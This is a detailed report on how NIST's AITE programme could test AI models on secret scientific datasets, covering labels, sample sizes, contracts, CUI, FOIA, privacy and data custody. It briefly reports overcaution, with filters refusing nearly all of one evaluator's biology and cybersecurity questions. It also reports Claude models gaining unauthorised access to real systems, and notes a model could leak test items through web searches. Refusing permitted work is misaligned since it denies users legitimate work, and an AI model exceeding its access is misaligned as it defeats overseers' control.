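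The answer format also affects what the test measures. In the genomics test, "some incorrect" is the right answer if even one variant is wrong. This is easy to score, but a model can answer correctly without having found the wrong variant. NIST doesn't state how many variants each prompt lists or where the wrong ones came from. The task resembles a curator's daily work if real software made the errors, but it may be much easier if someone altered correct variants at random.

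Small details, such as the order of the values in a model's answer, also need to be specified. In the quantum specification, NIST lists the states as double dot, single dot and no dot when it defines the task, but reverses the order when it describes the testing protocol, so a reader can't tell which number should come first. If the prompt used one order and the labels the other, even a perfect model would score badly. Nothing suggests that this happened. Printing the exact prompt would remove the doubt, but none of the three specifications includes one. The quantum and public safety tests use the same prompt for every trial, while the genomics prompt changes with the list of variants.

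The meaning of the numbers can also be unclear. NIST describes its quantum labels as the probability of each state. The labels in QFlow 2.0 look much the same, but a value of 0.1 for a single dot means that a tenth of the patch's area shows a single dot. Díaz Moreno and colleagues state that these values don't express uncertainty. Someone who is certain that a patch is mostly double dot with a little single dot at the edge might label it 0.9 double dot and 0.1 single dot if the values are fractions of area, but 1 and 0 if they are probabilities.

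A data provider can find most of these problems by writing out one complete trial, with the prompt, the image and a correct answer, and giving it to a specialist colleague who had no part in the project. If the colleague can't answer from the same material the model will get, something is missing. The provider also needs a rule for answers that break the format, such as probabilities that add up to 1.1. It should try the prompt on a few models with images that will never be part of the test, so that the test images don't leak.

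### Where the labels come from

NIST obtained its reference labels in three different ways and reports different amounts of evidence for them.

| Test | Source of the labels | Checks that NIST reports | Information missing from the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | An algorithm based on geometry and physics | Four experts independently inspected every labelled diagram | Rate of agreement, number of corrections, number of devices and original scans |
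| Genomics | A high-accuracy genome assembly, confirmed by experts | Earlier validation of the approach, and expert spot checks | Which genome, number of spot checks, origin of the wrong variants |
| Public safety | People who watched the scripted videos | None | Number of annotators, their agreement, share of trials with an event |

NIST doesn't name the quantum algorithm, but the outline it gives resembles Weber and Zwolak's method. Their program starts from a black-and-white map of the lines in a diagram, which a person helps prepare by choosing thresholds. From many points on the map, the program measures the distance to the nearest line in every direction and fits a polygon to the results. Hexagonal cells indicate two dots, and four-sided cells indicate a single dot in the centre.

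One central dot turns into two gradually, so the program needs a rule for the cases in between. It cuts each cell in half and calculates U, the share of the upper half taken up by the hexagon's pointed "roof", and L, the matching share for the "floor" of the lower half. The probability of a double dot is then

H = (U + L) / 0.8 if the average of U and L is at most 0.4, and H = 1 if it is higher.

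With the cutoff at 0.4, a cell with U = L = 0.2 gets a probability of 0.5. Raising the cutoff to 0.5 would lower that probability to 0.4. Weber and Zwolak say the right cutoff depends partly on the application, so the label is partly a convention. A model can interpret the image correctly and still give a different label, so a data provider that uses such a rule should state the rule in the specification.

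Weber and Zwolak tested the program on seven simulated devices, for which the true states are known. It labelled about 97% of the pixels correctly, even at up to three times the noise level they had estimated from real measurements. Double dots were the hardest state, and the program stopped recognising them reliably at somewhat higher noise. The true states in real scans are not known, so the researchers inspected those results themselves and consulted two outside experts, who largely agreed with the labels.

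AITE's inspection by four experts goes further, but it probably has the same weakness. An expert who sees a proposed label first may accept it when it is merely plausible. NIST's *AITE Test Results* describes the quantum labels as "expert-labeled", which overstates the experts' role, because the specification shows that an algorithm assigned the labels and experts approved them. NIST also doesn't say whether the four experts are the four task champions. If they are, the people who designed the test also checked its labels.

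Teams that label by hand have a related problem when the second annotator starts from the first one's answer. For *Automatic Charge State Tuning of 300 mm FDSOI Quantum Dots* (2026), one annotator traced the lines in each diagram, a second checked the work, and the team settled ambiguous cases in meetings. This catches slips, but a better procedure is for two experts to label the same random sample separately, record how often they agree, and only then discuss the differences. Their agreement rate gives readers an idea of how well a model could do. If two specialists agree on only 90% of the images, a model that matches the labels 95% of the time has probably learned one specialist's habits.

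### Checking labels against a second source

The genomics labels rest on the strongest kind of evidence if their assembly was made as carefully as the one for HG002. Hansen and colleagues made 38,037 small corrections to that assembly over three rounds, using data from several sequencing technologies. In the first two rounds, volunteers examined random examples from several large groups of proposed corrections, and the team applied a group only if more than half of its examples were right. The team then excluded 3,172 regions in which it still had low confidence, and could find no errors in the remaining 99.4% of the genome.

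The team also compared the assembly with an older benchmark and examined where they disagreed. In a random sample of 20 disagreements outside the long duplicated stretches of the genome, the new assembly was wrong twice. A data provider with two sources of labels, such as an algorithm and an old set of expert notes, can also check where they disagree. This finds far more errors per hour than rereading labels at random, but it misses mistakes that both sources share.

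Labels that are accurate across a whole genome may be less accurate in AITE's images, because NIST chose difficult regions. Many of the places that Hansen and colleagues excluded lie in repeated and duplicated sequences, where software also has the most trouble finding variants. The spot checks therefore have to use labels from the selected images, and enough of them. If an expert checks n random labels and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 100 checks with no mistakes, it could still be as high as about 3%, or 300 wrong labels among 10,000. NIST doesn't say how many labels its expert checked.

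The public safety test has the least documentation. Its specification omits the line on annotator agreement that the other two include. Its annotators watched videos, but the model gets only three still frames, mostly filmed from a distance. An event that is obvious in motion may be invisible in the stills, and the label would still be "yes". NIST could measure how often this happens by showing new annotators only the three frames.

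NIST doesn't explain how it picked frames from videos without an event. In videos with one, the frames show its start, middle and end. If the frames from videos without an event are closer together in time, less will change between them, and a model could score well by answering "yes" whenever a lot has changed. The videos are scripted, which makes it easier to know what happened in them, but actors may make an emergency look clearer than it would on a real street camera.

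### Recording what was left out

The choice of images can change a score as much as the choice of model. *PrecisionFDA Truth Challenge V2* (Olson, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 contest on finding variants in which the same entry won two of the categories for short DNA fragments. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and falsely reported variants, was 0.997 across all the regions tested and 0.969 in those that are difficult to map. It therefore fell short of a perfect score by about ten times as much in the difficult regions. NIST discloses that its genomics images come from such regions, so readers know not to take the results as typical of the whole genome. However, NIST does not explain how it chose the 641 patches for the quantum test.

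The study of the Delft diagrams provides an example of a useful record. Experts marked 4,000 diagrams as clean or noisy, and the team trained a classifier on their decisions and used it to select 9,850 diagrams with clear lines. Clean examples made sense because the aim was to train a model. If the same diagrams were used as a test, a reader would know from the record that the noisy ones were missing and that the scores would overstate how well models would perform in a laboratory with noisy devices.

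A data provider can keep a similar record in a short table that lists the starting number of images, the number removed at each step, and the reason. The table should include images dropped because the experts couldn't agree, since removing them makes the test easier. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) contains templates that can serve as a checklist, although NIST was still asking for ways to make them more specific.

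### How many trials are enough

The number of trials limits how precisely a test can measure a model. If a model answers a share p of n independent trials correctly, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a model that is right 80% of the time, the numbers of trials in AITE's tests would give these margins:

| Trials | 95% margin of error at 80% accuracy |
|---:|---:|
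| 641 | ±3.1 percentage points |
| 3,000 | ±1.4 percentage points |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 percentage points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many trials. At 80% accuracy, a laboratory needs about 1,540 trials for a margin of 2 points and about 6,150 for a margin of 1 point. Adding trials has much the same effect on AITE's metrics, although they are not simple accuracy and NIST estimates their uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the trials at random.

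The total number of trials can be misleading if one kind of trial is rare. If only 30 of 3,000 public safety trials contained an event and a model missed a fifth of them, the margin on its miss rate would be about ±14 points. With 1,500 events, it would be ±2. NIST doesn't publish the actual number of events, or the balance between correct and incorrect lists in the genomics test. Its interval for its example model's average error rate in genomics is about ±1.1 points, slightly wider than ±1.0, the maximum for 10,000 independent trials split evenly between the two. Perhaps one answer is much more common than the other, or NIST allowed for similarities between images.

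Similar images are a problem because the formula assumes that trials are independent. Patches from the same scan share a device, noise and quirks, so a model that misreads one is likely to misread others. If each scan supplies m patches and the correlation between results within a scan is r, the effective number of trials is n / (1 + (m − 1)r). For example, 640 patches from 32 scans, with 20 patches each and a correlation of 0.1, are equivalent to about 221 independent trials, and the margin at 80% accuracy grows from ±3.1 to ±5.3 points. A laboratory in this position gains more from measuring another device than from cutting more patches. The 756 hand-labelled diagrams in QFlow 2.0 come from only two devices, so they provide little evidence of how well a model would perform on a third.

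Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, explains that NIST's statistical guidance makes a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which needs its own calculation. A laboratory that wants to know how a model will handle next year's images needs to estimate accuracy on the wider population. It can get a reasonable estimate only if the test images are a fair sample of its work and the specification identifies the device, patient or video each image came from.

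### Dividing a collection into open and secret parts

A laboratory with plenty of data can publish some of it and keep the rest secret. The open part shows developers the task and gives the laboratory something to publish early. But training on the open part can raise scores on the secret part, as the experiments with half-leaked benchmarks showed. This risk is greater when the two parts are more alike.

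The variant-finding contest that Olson and colleagues describe used such a split. Twenty teams received sequencing data for HG002 and both his parents. The latest reference answers for HG002 were public, but those for the parents stayed hidden until the contest closed. The organisers ranked the teams on the parents. They also divided each entry's error rate on the parents by its error rate on HG002. A ratio above 1 can be a sign that a method was tuned too closely to the public answers. For most entries based on one common type of short-read data, the ratio was close to 1, with a median of 1.06. It was higher for the best-performing entries, all of which used machine learning and a newer type of data with longer reads.

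Olson and colleagues describe this only as possible over-fitting, because the split had flaws. The son inherited his variants from his parents, whose genomes served as the hidden test, and older answers for the easier parts of the parents' genomes were already public. For another sequencing technology, the teams did better on the parents than on the son, probably because the parents' data were more thorough. A gap between open and hidden scores is informative only when both parts of the dataset are of similar quality and come from unrelated sources.

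A laboratory should therefore divide its data by source, not by image. All the images from one patient, family, device or video belong in the same part. If a laboratory has 2,000 images, 50 from each of 40 devices, it could publish the images from 4 devices, submit those from 30 as the secret test, and hold back those from the other 6 for a later version. It should assign the devices at random within each type to make the parts as similar in difficulty as the numbers allow. It also needs to ask the custodian before publishing anything, because NIST does not say in its road map whether a partly published collection still counts as inaccessible to others.

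## Agreeing who may use the data and for what

A laboratory with a finished dataset needs a contract before it sends the images to a custodian. Anyone who joins AITE has to accept an Evaluation Plan and a Participation Agreement. NIST doesn't set out the agreement's terms in AITE's road map, overview, question page or test specifications, so a data provider has to ask for the text and read it before promising anything.

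The scientist who collected the images often can't sign the agreement, because universities generally own their researchers' data and have a contracts office that signs instead. Funders may also have claims on the data. Since 2023 the US National Institutes of Health has expected grant holders to share their data by the time they publish the related paper or the grant ends, whichever comes first. A laboratory under that policy would have to justify keeping its images secret for a test. Federal grant rules also let the government obtain and reuse data produced under an award, whatever the laboratory agrees with NIST.

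A contract is very important here because US copyright protects creative expression, not facts. Without one, a laboratory may have little legal claim against someone who copies its plots of measured voltages.

### The terms NIST has disclosed

The agreement has to settle nine questions, and NIST has publicly answered only some of them for AITE.

| Question | NIST's public answer | Still unknown |
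|---|---|---|
| Who owns the data? | None | Whether NIST receives a licence, and for how long |
| What may NIST do with them? | Run and score models, and keep the data out of training | Whether NIST may also use them in other research |
| Who may see them? | None beyond CUI protection | Whether contractors or model hosts may |
| May NIST pass them on? | None beyond CUI protection | Whether other agencies, or other parts of NIST, may have them |
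| How will NIST secure them? | As CUI | Which computers will hold them |
| When will NIST delete them? | None; testing is "ongoing" | Any end date |
| Can the provider withdraw? | None | The notice period, and what happens to old scores |
| Who publishes what? | NIST posts every submitted model's scores and updates its summary reports at least once a year | Whether the provider sees results first or may write its own paper |
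| Who pays if something goes wrong? | None | Any remedy for a leak |

On its question page, NIST promises security sufficient for CUI for all submissions, but in the road map it lists that security among its aims for the finished programme, so the promise is less firm than it looks. NIST may only have listed it because AITE will one day hold other agencies' operational records, which could be harder to guard than a laboratory's images. A data provider can ask whether the computers that will hold its dataset are already approved to store CUI.

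### What CUI status requires

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), information qualifies as CUI only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to control it, so an agency's promise to protect a dataset isn't enough. Marking something as CUI when it doesn't qualify counts as misuse. NIST hasn't named the legal basis it relies on for AITE, so a data provider should ask which category in the CUI Registry, the official list, covers its data. A manufacturer's confidential measurements probably fit an obvious category, but a university's leftover images may not.

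If the data do qualify, staff must keep them in an area or system with adequate controls and may share them only for a "lawful Government purpose". The same limit applies to copying, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). According to the copy of the rule on the website CustomsMobile, staff may destroy the data only when the agency no longer needs them and approved records schedules allow it, so NIST may not be free to promise deletion on demand. The laboratory's own copy doesn't become CUI, because it never came from the government, and the laboratory can keep using it as before.

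"Lawful Government purpose" covers any activity that the US government authorises or recognises as within its legal powers, so CUI status alone wouldn't stop NIST from lending the images to another agency. Current policy also favours sharing. In September 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which runs the CUI programme, issued a notice that brings the programme further into line with an executive order against "information silos" (ISOO, 2026). A data provider who wants the images to stay within AITE needs a clause requiring that.

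CUI status doesn't guarantee that no developer sees the data, either. AITE's purpose is to test models, so NIST could reasonably argue that sending an image to a model on its developer's servers serves a lawful government purpose. The developer would then receive the image without anyone breaking the rule. The agreement should state whether NIST may use models hosted this way, and on what conditions. One condition could be zero data retention, which means the host promises not to keep inputs and outputs. NIST sought this from companies that might host models for CAISI, MeriTalk's Weslan Hansen reported in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI is also working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential.

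The CUI rule binds companies and other outsiders only through their agreements with the government. The law firm Clark Hill's *New ISOO Guidance Requires Clearer Contract Direction on CUI* (2026) reports that every contract requiring access to CUI must now include specific guidance from the agency. Lee's *The FAR Overhaul's CUI Rule Heads to Formal Rulemaking* (2026) says a standard clause for all federal contracts was still a proposal in June. A data provider can therefore ask to see the CUI terms in the contract of any company that will help run the tests.

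If NIST or a contractor mishandles the data, the provider can't sue under the CUI rule, which expressly creates no enforceable rights. The National Archives' *Non-Disclosure Agreement* is a template for outsiders who receive CUI. People who sign it must promptly report unauthorised disclosures to officials and may face civil or criminal penalties for breaking it, but only the government or the outside organisation authorised to receive the CUI may enforce it. The laboratory that supplied the data has no role in reporting or enforcement unless its own contract gives it one.

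### The ARIA agreement as a starting point

NIST's *Data Transfer Agreement* for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) is the closest public guide to the terms NIST might offer. In ARIA, people try out chatbots and assessors judge the conversations. The agreement covers applications, not test datasets. The company gives NIST software and passwords for connecting to its chatbot, which keeps running on the company's own servers. In AITE, the secret dataset itself moves to NIST, so some clauses that suit ARIA would leave the dataset exposed.

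Under the ARIA agreement, NIST may use the company's proprietary material only for the research described in an appendix. It may not redistribute the material except as the agreement explicitly allows, and the company stays free to use it and give it to others. A data provider could keep this arrangement but should narrow the purpose, since training a model on the images could also count as research. A suitable clause might be:

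> NIST may use the dataset only to run and score AI models in AITE on the task in Appendix A. NIST will not use the dataset, or let anyone else use it, to train or adapt a model or to produce similar test items. NIST will not give the dataset to another agency or another NIST programme without the provider's written consent.

The publication terms need the biggest change. In ARIA, NIST may publish anonymised logs of the conversations, including what people typed, and share them with other companies in the programme. That does little harm when the users' questions are not secret. In AITE, the model's inputs are the test items, so the same wording would let NIST publish the images or give them to model providers. The data provider needs a definition of confidential material that covers the images, prompts and labels, and any model output that would reveal them. The provider should also agree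 with NIST how many example images NIST may print in reports, when NIST will show it the results, and when the provider may publish its own paper.

ARIA's deletion clause requires NIST to delete the proprietary material within 60 days of the project's end, except for one securely stored copy that it may keep solely to show it complied with laws and policies. AITE has no planned end, so under the same clause the 60 days might never start. A data provider could tie deletion to the retirement of its test, with a fixed latest date, or agree to a scheduled release of old items instead. It could also ask whether NIST could keep a digital fingerprint of the files instead of the full copy, since a fingerprint can confirm which files NIST used without containing any images. If records law requires the full copy, the agreement should at least limit who can open it.

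Either side can end the ARIA agreement on 30 days' notice. If the company does so, NIST must stop using its application within 30 days of the notice. But the 60-day deadline for deletion still runs from the end of the whole project, even if the company withdraws earlier. A data provider should require deletion within a fixed time after either its withdrawal or the end of the project. It can reasonably let NIST keep published scores, because model providers have an interest in them too.

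The agreement expires on 1 February 2027, and no clause expressly extends its duties beyond that date. For a secret test, the duty of confidentiality should last until the data provider releases the data.

ARIA's terms on contractors are better because NIST remains responsible for its obligations even if it delegates work to contractors, who may build the test site and handle the conversations. A data provider would want to keep this clause and add a list of the contractors, a ban on using any that develop competing models, and a right to object to new ones.

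On liability, the agreement cites federal statutes, including the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some claims for negligence by government employees but not by contractors, and the Anti-Deficiency Act, which prevents agencies from promising money that Congress hasn't provided. NIST is therefore unlikely to agree to cover all losses from a leak. A data provider may do better to ask for things that require little of NIST, such as notice within three days of a suspected leak, access to the relevant records, and the right to publish its data immediately. The ARIA agreement doesn't require anyone to tell the provider about a leak.

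Other clauses could stay as they are. The company may not claim or imply that the government endorses its product, and it gives no warranty that its material is accurate or free of other people's rights. A data provider would benefit from the same warranty disclaimer, although NIST may reasonably want some assurance that the provider had the right to supply the data.

### Other NIST contracts

NIST also has a general template for receiving confidential information, the *Non-Disclosure Agreement for Receipt of Proprietary Information*. It lists the employees who will receive the information and limits access to colleagues who need to review it. NIST may use the information only for internal experiments or evaluation. These limits are stricter than ARIA's, but NIST's duty to protect the information covers only material that the owner has marked as confidential, and it ends three years after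 receipt. A laboratory that supplied images in January 2027 would lose this protection in January 2030, perhaps while NIST was still testing models on them.

Members of the NIST AI Consortium sign a kind of research agreement called a CRADA. Whether this is more suitable depends largely on the version. In a template for projects at NIST's cybersecurity centre, NIST and the collaborator agree not to exchange any proprietary information, which rules out a secret dataset. NIST also disclaims responsibility for its contractors' conduct, though it accepts that responsibility in ARIA. It intends to sign identical terms with every member. The collaborator keeps ownership of what it contributes and gets it back at the end.

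That template suits a group building something it will publish. A CRADA between NIST and a single laboratory could have different terms. The law behind CRADAs also forbids federal laboratories from disclosing a partner's confidential commercial information, a protection that an ordinary data transfer agreement may lack. For a company, this may be reason enough to ask NIST for a CRADA.

### Freedom-of-information requests

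Once NIST holds a dataset and uses it in a test, the dataset probably counts as an agency record. Anyone can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), including an AI company that wants the test answers. Requests can end in court. For example, Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Complaint* (2024) opened a lawsuit against NIST and its parent department over records the foundation had requested.

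NIST must use FOIA's own exemptions to decide whether to release a record, regardless of any CUI marking. If it released a dataset, it might still have to protect its own copy as CUI. Under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone who received the data through FOIA would not count as an outside holder with CUI duties, and could presumably train a model on the data.

Exemption 4 matters most to data providers. It covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a "person", a term that includes companies and universities. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) arose from a newspaper's request for individual shops' food-stamp sales. The Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government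 under an assurance of privacy. The owner no longer has to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm.

AITE's conditions should help a data provider meet this test, because the data must already be inaccessible to others and NIST promises to protect them. The provider can strengthen its position by marking the files as confidential, keeping a list of everyone with access, and getting the assurance of privacy in writing.

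A university may have more trouble showing that its data is "commercial". In *Washington Research Project v. Department of Health, Education, and Welfare* (1974), a federal appeals court held that FOIA's Exemption 4 did not cover the research designs in non-commercial scientists' grant applications. A chip manufacturer's images would probably qualify, but a physics department's might not unless the department had a real commercial interest in them, such as a plan to license them. A department with such an interest should say so when it submits the data. A CRADA doesn't fully solve the problem, because the CRADA law uses FOIA's definition of confidential commercial information.

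Even when an exemption applies, the agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado noted, quoting the statute. NIST might be able to withhold the images and labels but still have to release the prompt or the correspondence with the laboratory. A data provider should therefore keep descriptions of individual test items out of its emails.

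An executive order from 1987 normally requires an agency to notify a business and let it object before releasing information the business has marked as confidential. If the agency decides to release the information anyway, the business can ask a court to stop it. The agreement should name a contact who will still be around in several years, so that the notice doesn't go to a postdoctoral researcher who has left.

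Agencies invoke Exemption 4 for information about AI testing. In October 2026 the White House's cyber office withheld 28 records identifying "trusted partners" with early access to an AI model, partly because it had derived the names from companies' confidential customer lists. The office also cited national security, which would rarely justify withholding a laboratory's images of quantum dots. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) found no court ruling on the office's decision.

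### Data about people

The laboratory's agreement isn't enough to share medical scans, genomes or videos of people, because those people may have consented only to certain uses and privacy law may limit what the laboratory can hand over.

The Common Rule, which NIST's parent department, the Department of Commerce, has adopted, covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund using identifiable private information about living people. Unless an exemption applies, researchers need the subjects' informed consent or a waiver from an ethics board. If the researchers can't readily work out who the people are, the work doesn't count as research on human subjects under the rule. But if patients signed a form limiting their scans to studies of one disease, or to researchers at one hospital, that hospital shouldn't send the scans to NIST without new permission, even after removing the names.

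US hospitals also have to follow the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It offers several ways to supply records for research:

- The patient authorises the disclosure in writing.
- An ethics or privacy board waives the need for authorisation.
- The hospital removes names and other direct identifiers but keeps some details, such as dates, and the recipient signs a data use agreement.
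- The hospital de-identifies the records, either by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier or by having an expert confirm that the risk of identification is very small.

The hospital can't contribute the records unless one of these applies. Even then, the agreement with NIST matters, because HIPAA binds healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that work for them, and generally wouldn't cover the data once NIST has it.

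Genomes are harder to make anonymous, because anyone with another DNA sample from the same person can match the two. HIPAA's list of identifiers doesn't name DNA sequences, so an expert's assessment is safer than just removing the listed identifiers. A laboratory that got genomes from a controlled-access archive usually can't contribute them, since such archives generally forbid users to pass data on. European data come with further conditions on health and genetic information and on transfers to the United States.

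AITE's own tests give little guidance. NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) has no entry for donors' consent. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) uses scripted videos, whose actors can give permission before filming. Route Fifty's *NIST tackles video analytics for public safety* (2021) reported that privacy had made it difficult to find test videos for an earlier NIST project. The published ARIA agreement is for "non-human or animal data", so a hospital contributing patient data would need a different form.

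De-identification can also make scans harder to protect from a FOIA request. Exemption 6 lets an agency withhold medical and similar files when releasing them would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy. This is harder to argue once a hospital has removed every link to its patients, and a non-profit hospital may not be able to show that the scans are commercial. Before handing over the scans, the hospital should ask NIST's lawyers which exemption they would use to withhold them.

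## Testing models without showing developers the data

With an agreement in place, the custodian has to show the images to AI models without showing them to the companies that make the models. This is easy with an open-weight model, whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) anyone can download. The custodian copies the model to its own computers, so nobody else sees the questions.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't release the weights of the strongest models of late 2026, so customers use these models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Encryption protects an image on the way, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can read it, so whoever runs the server, usually the developer, receives the whole test.

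Developers could let evaluators keep their test data private by lending them the model weights, but the weights are very valuable and could be dangerous if misused. Some evaluators, mostly those with close ties to the developer, get direct access for safety tests. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model just to keep a benchmark secret.

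### Where the data can leak

The model's server is only one of the places where a dataset can leak. The first risk is the transfer to the custodian. AITE's three launch datasets are about 0.5, 1.1 and 9 gigabytes, so all of them would fit on a memory stick, which makes them easy to deliver but also easy to steal. A laboratory can protect the files by encrypting them, sending the password by another route, and deleting any copy left on a file-sharing service.

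Some benchmark organizers also restrict who sees the test data and guard against conflicts of interest. MLCommons, the consortium behind MedPerf, had the secret prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark written under strict non-disclosure terms and didn't share them widely even within its own working groups. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, gives its donors no access to secret tasks. Staff and board members with an interest in a company whose models it tests must disclose that interest and stay out of decisions about the company.

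During the test, software combines each image with a prompt and sends both to the model. A prompt that stays the same for every trial reveals only the task. But NIST's genomics prompts list the supposed variants, so leaking the text alone would expose part of that test.

The custodian can keep the reference labels and compare them with the model's answers afterwards. This gives the test limited protection, because a developer that had the images could often work out the labels, for example by using a published labelling method or paying people to look at the public safety frames.

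Logs are another risk. The company running a model may record requests to bill customers or detect abuse, and the custodian's own software may save them to help staff find errors. Even with an open-weight model, an outside host may record requests.

The model's answers need the same protection as the questions, because a model that explains its reasoning may describe the image in detail. ARC Prize publishes full outputs for its public tasks, which helps outsiders find mistakes, but a custodian can't do that for secret items without revealing them. Printing an example image in a report also reveals it.

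Finally, the model itself can leak the data if it has internet access. ARC Prize keeps web search off because a model could put part of a secret task into a search query. Telling the model to stay offline isn't a reliable substitute for blocking the connection. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* links to the company's July 2026 report of three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. AITE's launch tasks only require a model to look at images and answer, so NIST doesn't need to give it any tools.

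A custodian can arrange the test in four main ways, which differ in whom the data provider must trust and which models can take part. One uses a secure enclave, a computing environment whose hardware encrypts its memory so that the machine's operator can't read it.

| Arrangement | Whom the data provider must trust | Main cost | Models it admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model runs on the custodian's machines | The custodian and its contractors | Computers, and staff to get each model working | Open-weight models, and any that developers hand over |
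| The custodian queries the developer's service | The custodian, each developer, and any cloud company in between | Fees for each query | Most commercial models, if the developer accepts the terms |
| The model travels to the data holder | The data holder's own staff, and the software that arrives | The data holder's computers and staff time | Open-weight models, and any that developers will send out |
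| Both sides use a secure enclave | The chip maker, the cloud company, and whoever checks the code | Legal agreements, code review and rented hardware | Closed models in principle, but only small ones so far |

### Running the model on the custodian's machines

NIST has long tested face-recognition software by running programs that developers submit on photographs the developers never see. It did the same for Activities in Extended Video (ActEV), a series of tests for software that finds events in long videos, such as a person opening a car's trunk.

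In 2019 NIST ran open and sequestered versions of ActEV side by side. In the open version, teams received the test videos, ran their software on their own computers, and sent NIST the results. They had to promise not to work out the answers by watching the videos, but NIST had no obvious way to check. In the sequestered version, teams submitted software that could run from a standard set of commands. NIST ran it on its own hardware, using hidden videos, and posted the scores. The teams could still download other footage from the same collection to develop their software.

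The *2026 NIST GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan* (NIST, 2026) sets stricter technical rules for a newer NIST programme. Teams submit a container, which is a package holding a program and everything it needs to run, including the model's weights. NIST runs the container without a network connection. The program can read the test data but not change them, and it can write only to a separate folder.

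With the network off, even a program designed to steal the data can only copy them into its output folder, so the custodian has to be careful about what it returns to the developer. Scores are fairly safe, but an error log from a crashed program might contain test items, so someone should read the log before sending it back.

This arrangement protects the data well, but it costs the custodian more as models grow. A program that searches video may run on one machine, whereas a large language model can need many expensive processors and an engineer who knows how to set it up. The arrangement also excludes any company that won't hand over its weights.

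ARC Prize faces the same limit. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes two hidden sets of 120 tasks each for the ARC-AGI-2 test. The organisers send the "semi-private" tasks to commercial APIs and admit that some may leak. They don't send the private tasks to outside services, and consider them "theoretically free from leakage". But tests on the private set run without internet access, so ARC Prize can't use it to test the models people most want to compare, such as GPT and Claude, which run only behind an API.

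### Querying the developer's service

To test those models, ARC Prize requires every company involved to promise zero data retention. This gives people less time to copy a question, but an outsider can't easily confirm that a company deleted everything.

ARC Prize acknowledges this weakness, which is why it calls the set semi-private. It signs confidentiality agreements where they apply and releases a new version of its test roughly once a year. It also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks, since a narrowing gap can be a sign that the hidden tasks have leaked. This check becomes less useful once models get nearly everything right. In ARC Prize's *Results*, five models from autumn 2026 all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which leaves very little room for a gap.

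The risk also grows with the number of companies. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has an independent 1% chance of accidentally training on the data. Sending the dataset to six companies then carries a risk of about 6% that at least one will do so. The custodian can reduce this risk by testing only the models the data provider wants to know about.

The arrangement is otherwise convenient because the custodian needs hardly any equipment and can test a new model on the day it comes out. Fees depend on how much the model reads and writes. ARC Prize limits each run to $10,000, or about $83 for each of the 120 tasks. The same budget would allow only $1 for each of the 10,000 trials in AITE's genomics test. That should be enough for a short answer about one image, but may not be if the model reasons at length before answering.

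### When a developer insists on keeping the data

Zero data retention depends on the developer's consent, and in June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering it for its strongest models. When it released Claude Fable 5, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic says it introduced the rule for safety, because checking each request separately and then discarding it can miss serious misuse, such as a cyberattack, that is spread over many sessions and accounts. It also says it has never trained on business customers' data without permission.

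That promise didn't satisfy every evaluator. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the new rule would have applied to its hidden tasks. Other evaluators also withheld their private prompts. A custodian in this position must choose between protecting the dataset and including one of the models contributors most want to see.

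Buying the model through another company doesn't avoid the rule, which also applies on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Anthropic may also keep prompts longer than 30 days if they become part of a safety investigation. This could matter for scientific datasets, because Anthropic's filters screened requests to Fable 5 for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. One evaluator, Vals AI, found that the model refused nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. The filters could plausibly flag harmless prompts about human genes too.

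The filters also show that a custodian has to trust a hosted service to use the right model. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions the filters flagged. Anthropic's coding app, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer. Through the API, the service refused flagged questions unless the evaluator had turned on the same substitution. A custodian therefore needs to record which model answered in each trial, and anyone reading the scores needs to know how the custodian counted refusals.

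In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the retained data in their own cloud account and encrypt them with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search recent requests for signs of misuse, but they send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. This arrangement would protect a custodian's test questions much better than leaving them in a developer's storage, but the developer's systems would still process them in readable form.

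Anthropic is temporarily letting eligible customers use zero data retention with its Fable models while it introduces the new system. Anthropic can change or withdraw the offer, which covers a customer's "own internal business applications". A government test of someone else's dataset may not qualify. ARC Prize has since published scores for Claude Fable 5.2, dated 9 November 2026. Its policy requires zero data retention from all companies it tests, so it presumably got acceptable terms, but it doesn't list them with the results.

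A custodian should check the terms for each model before each round of testing. An agreement that allows zero data retention may not cover a model that the same company releases a month later.

### Sending the model to the data

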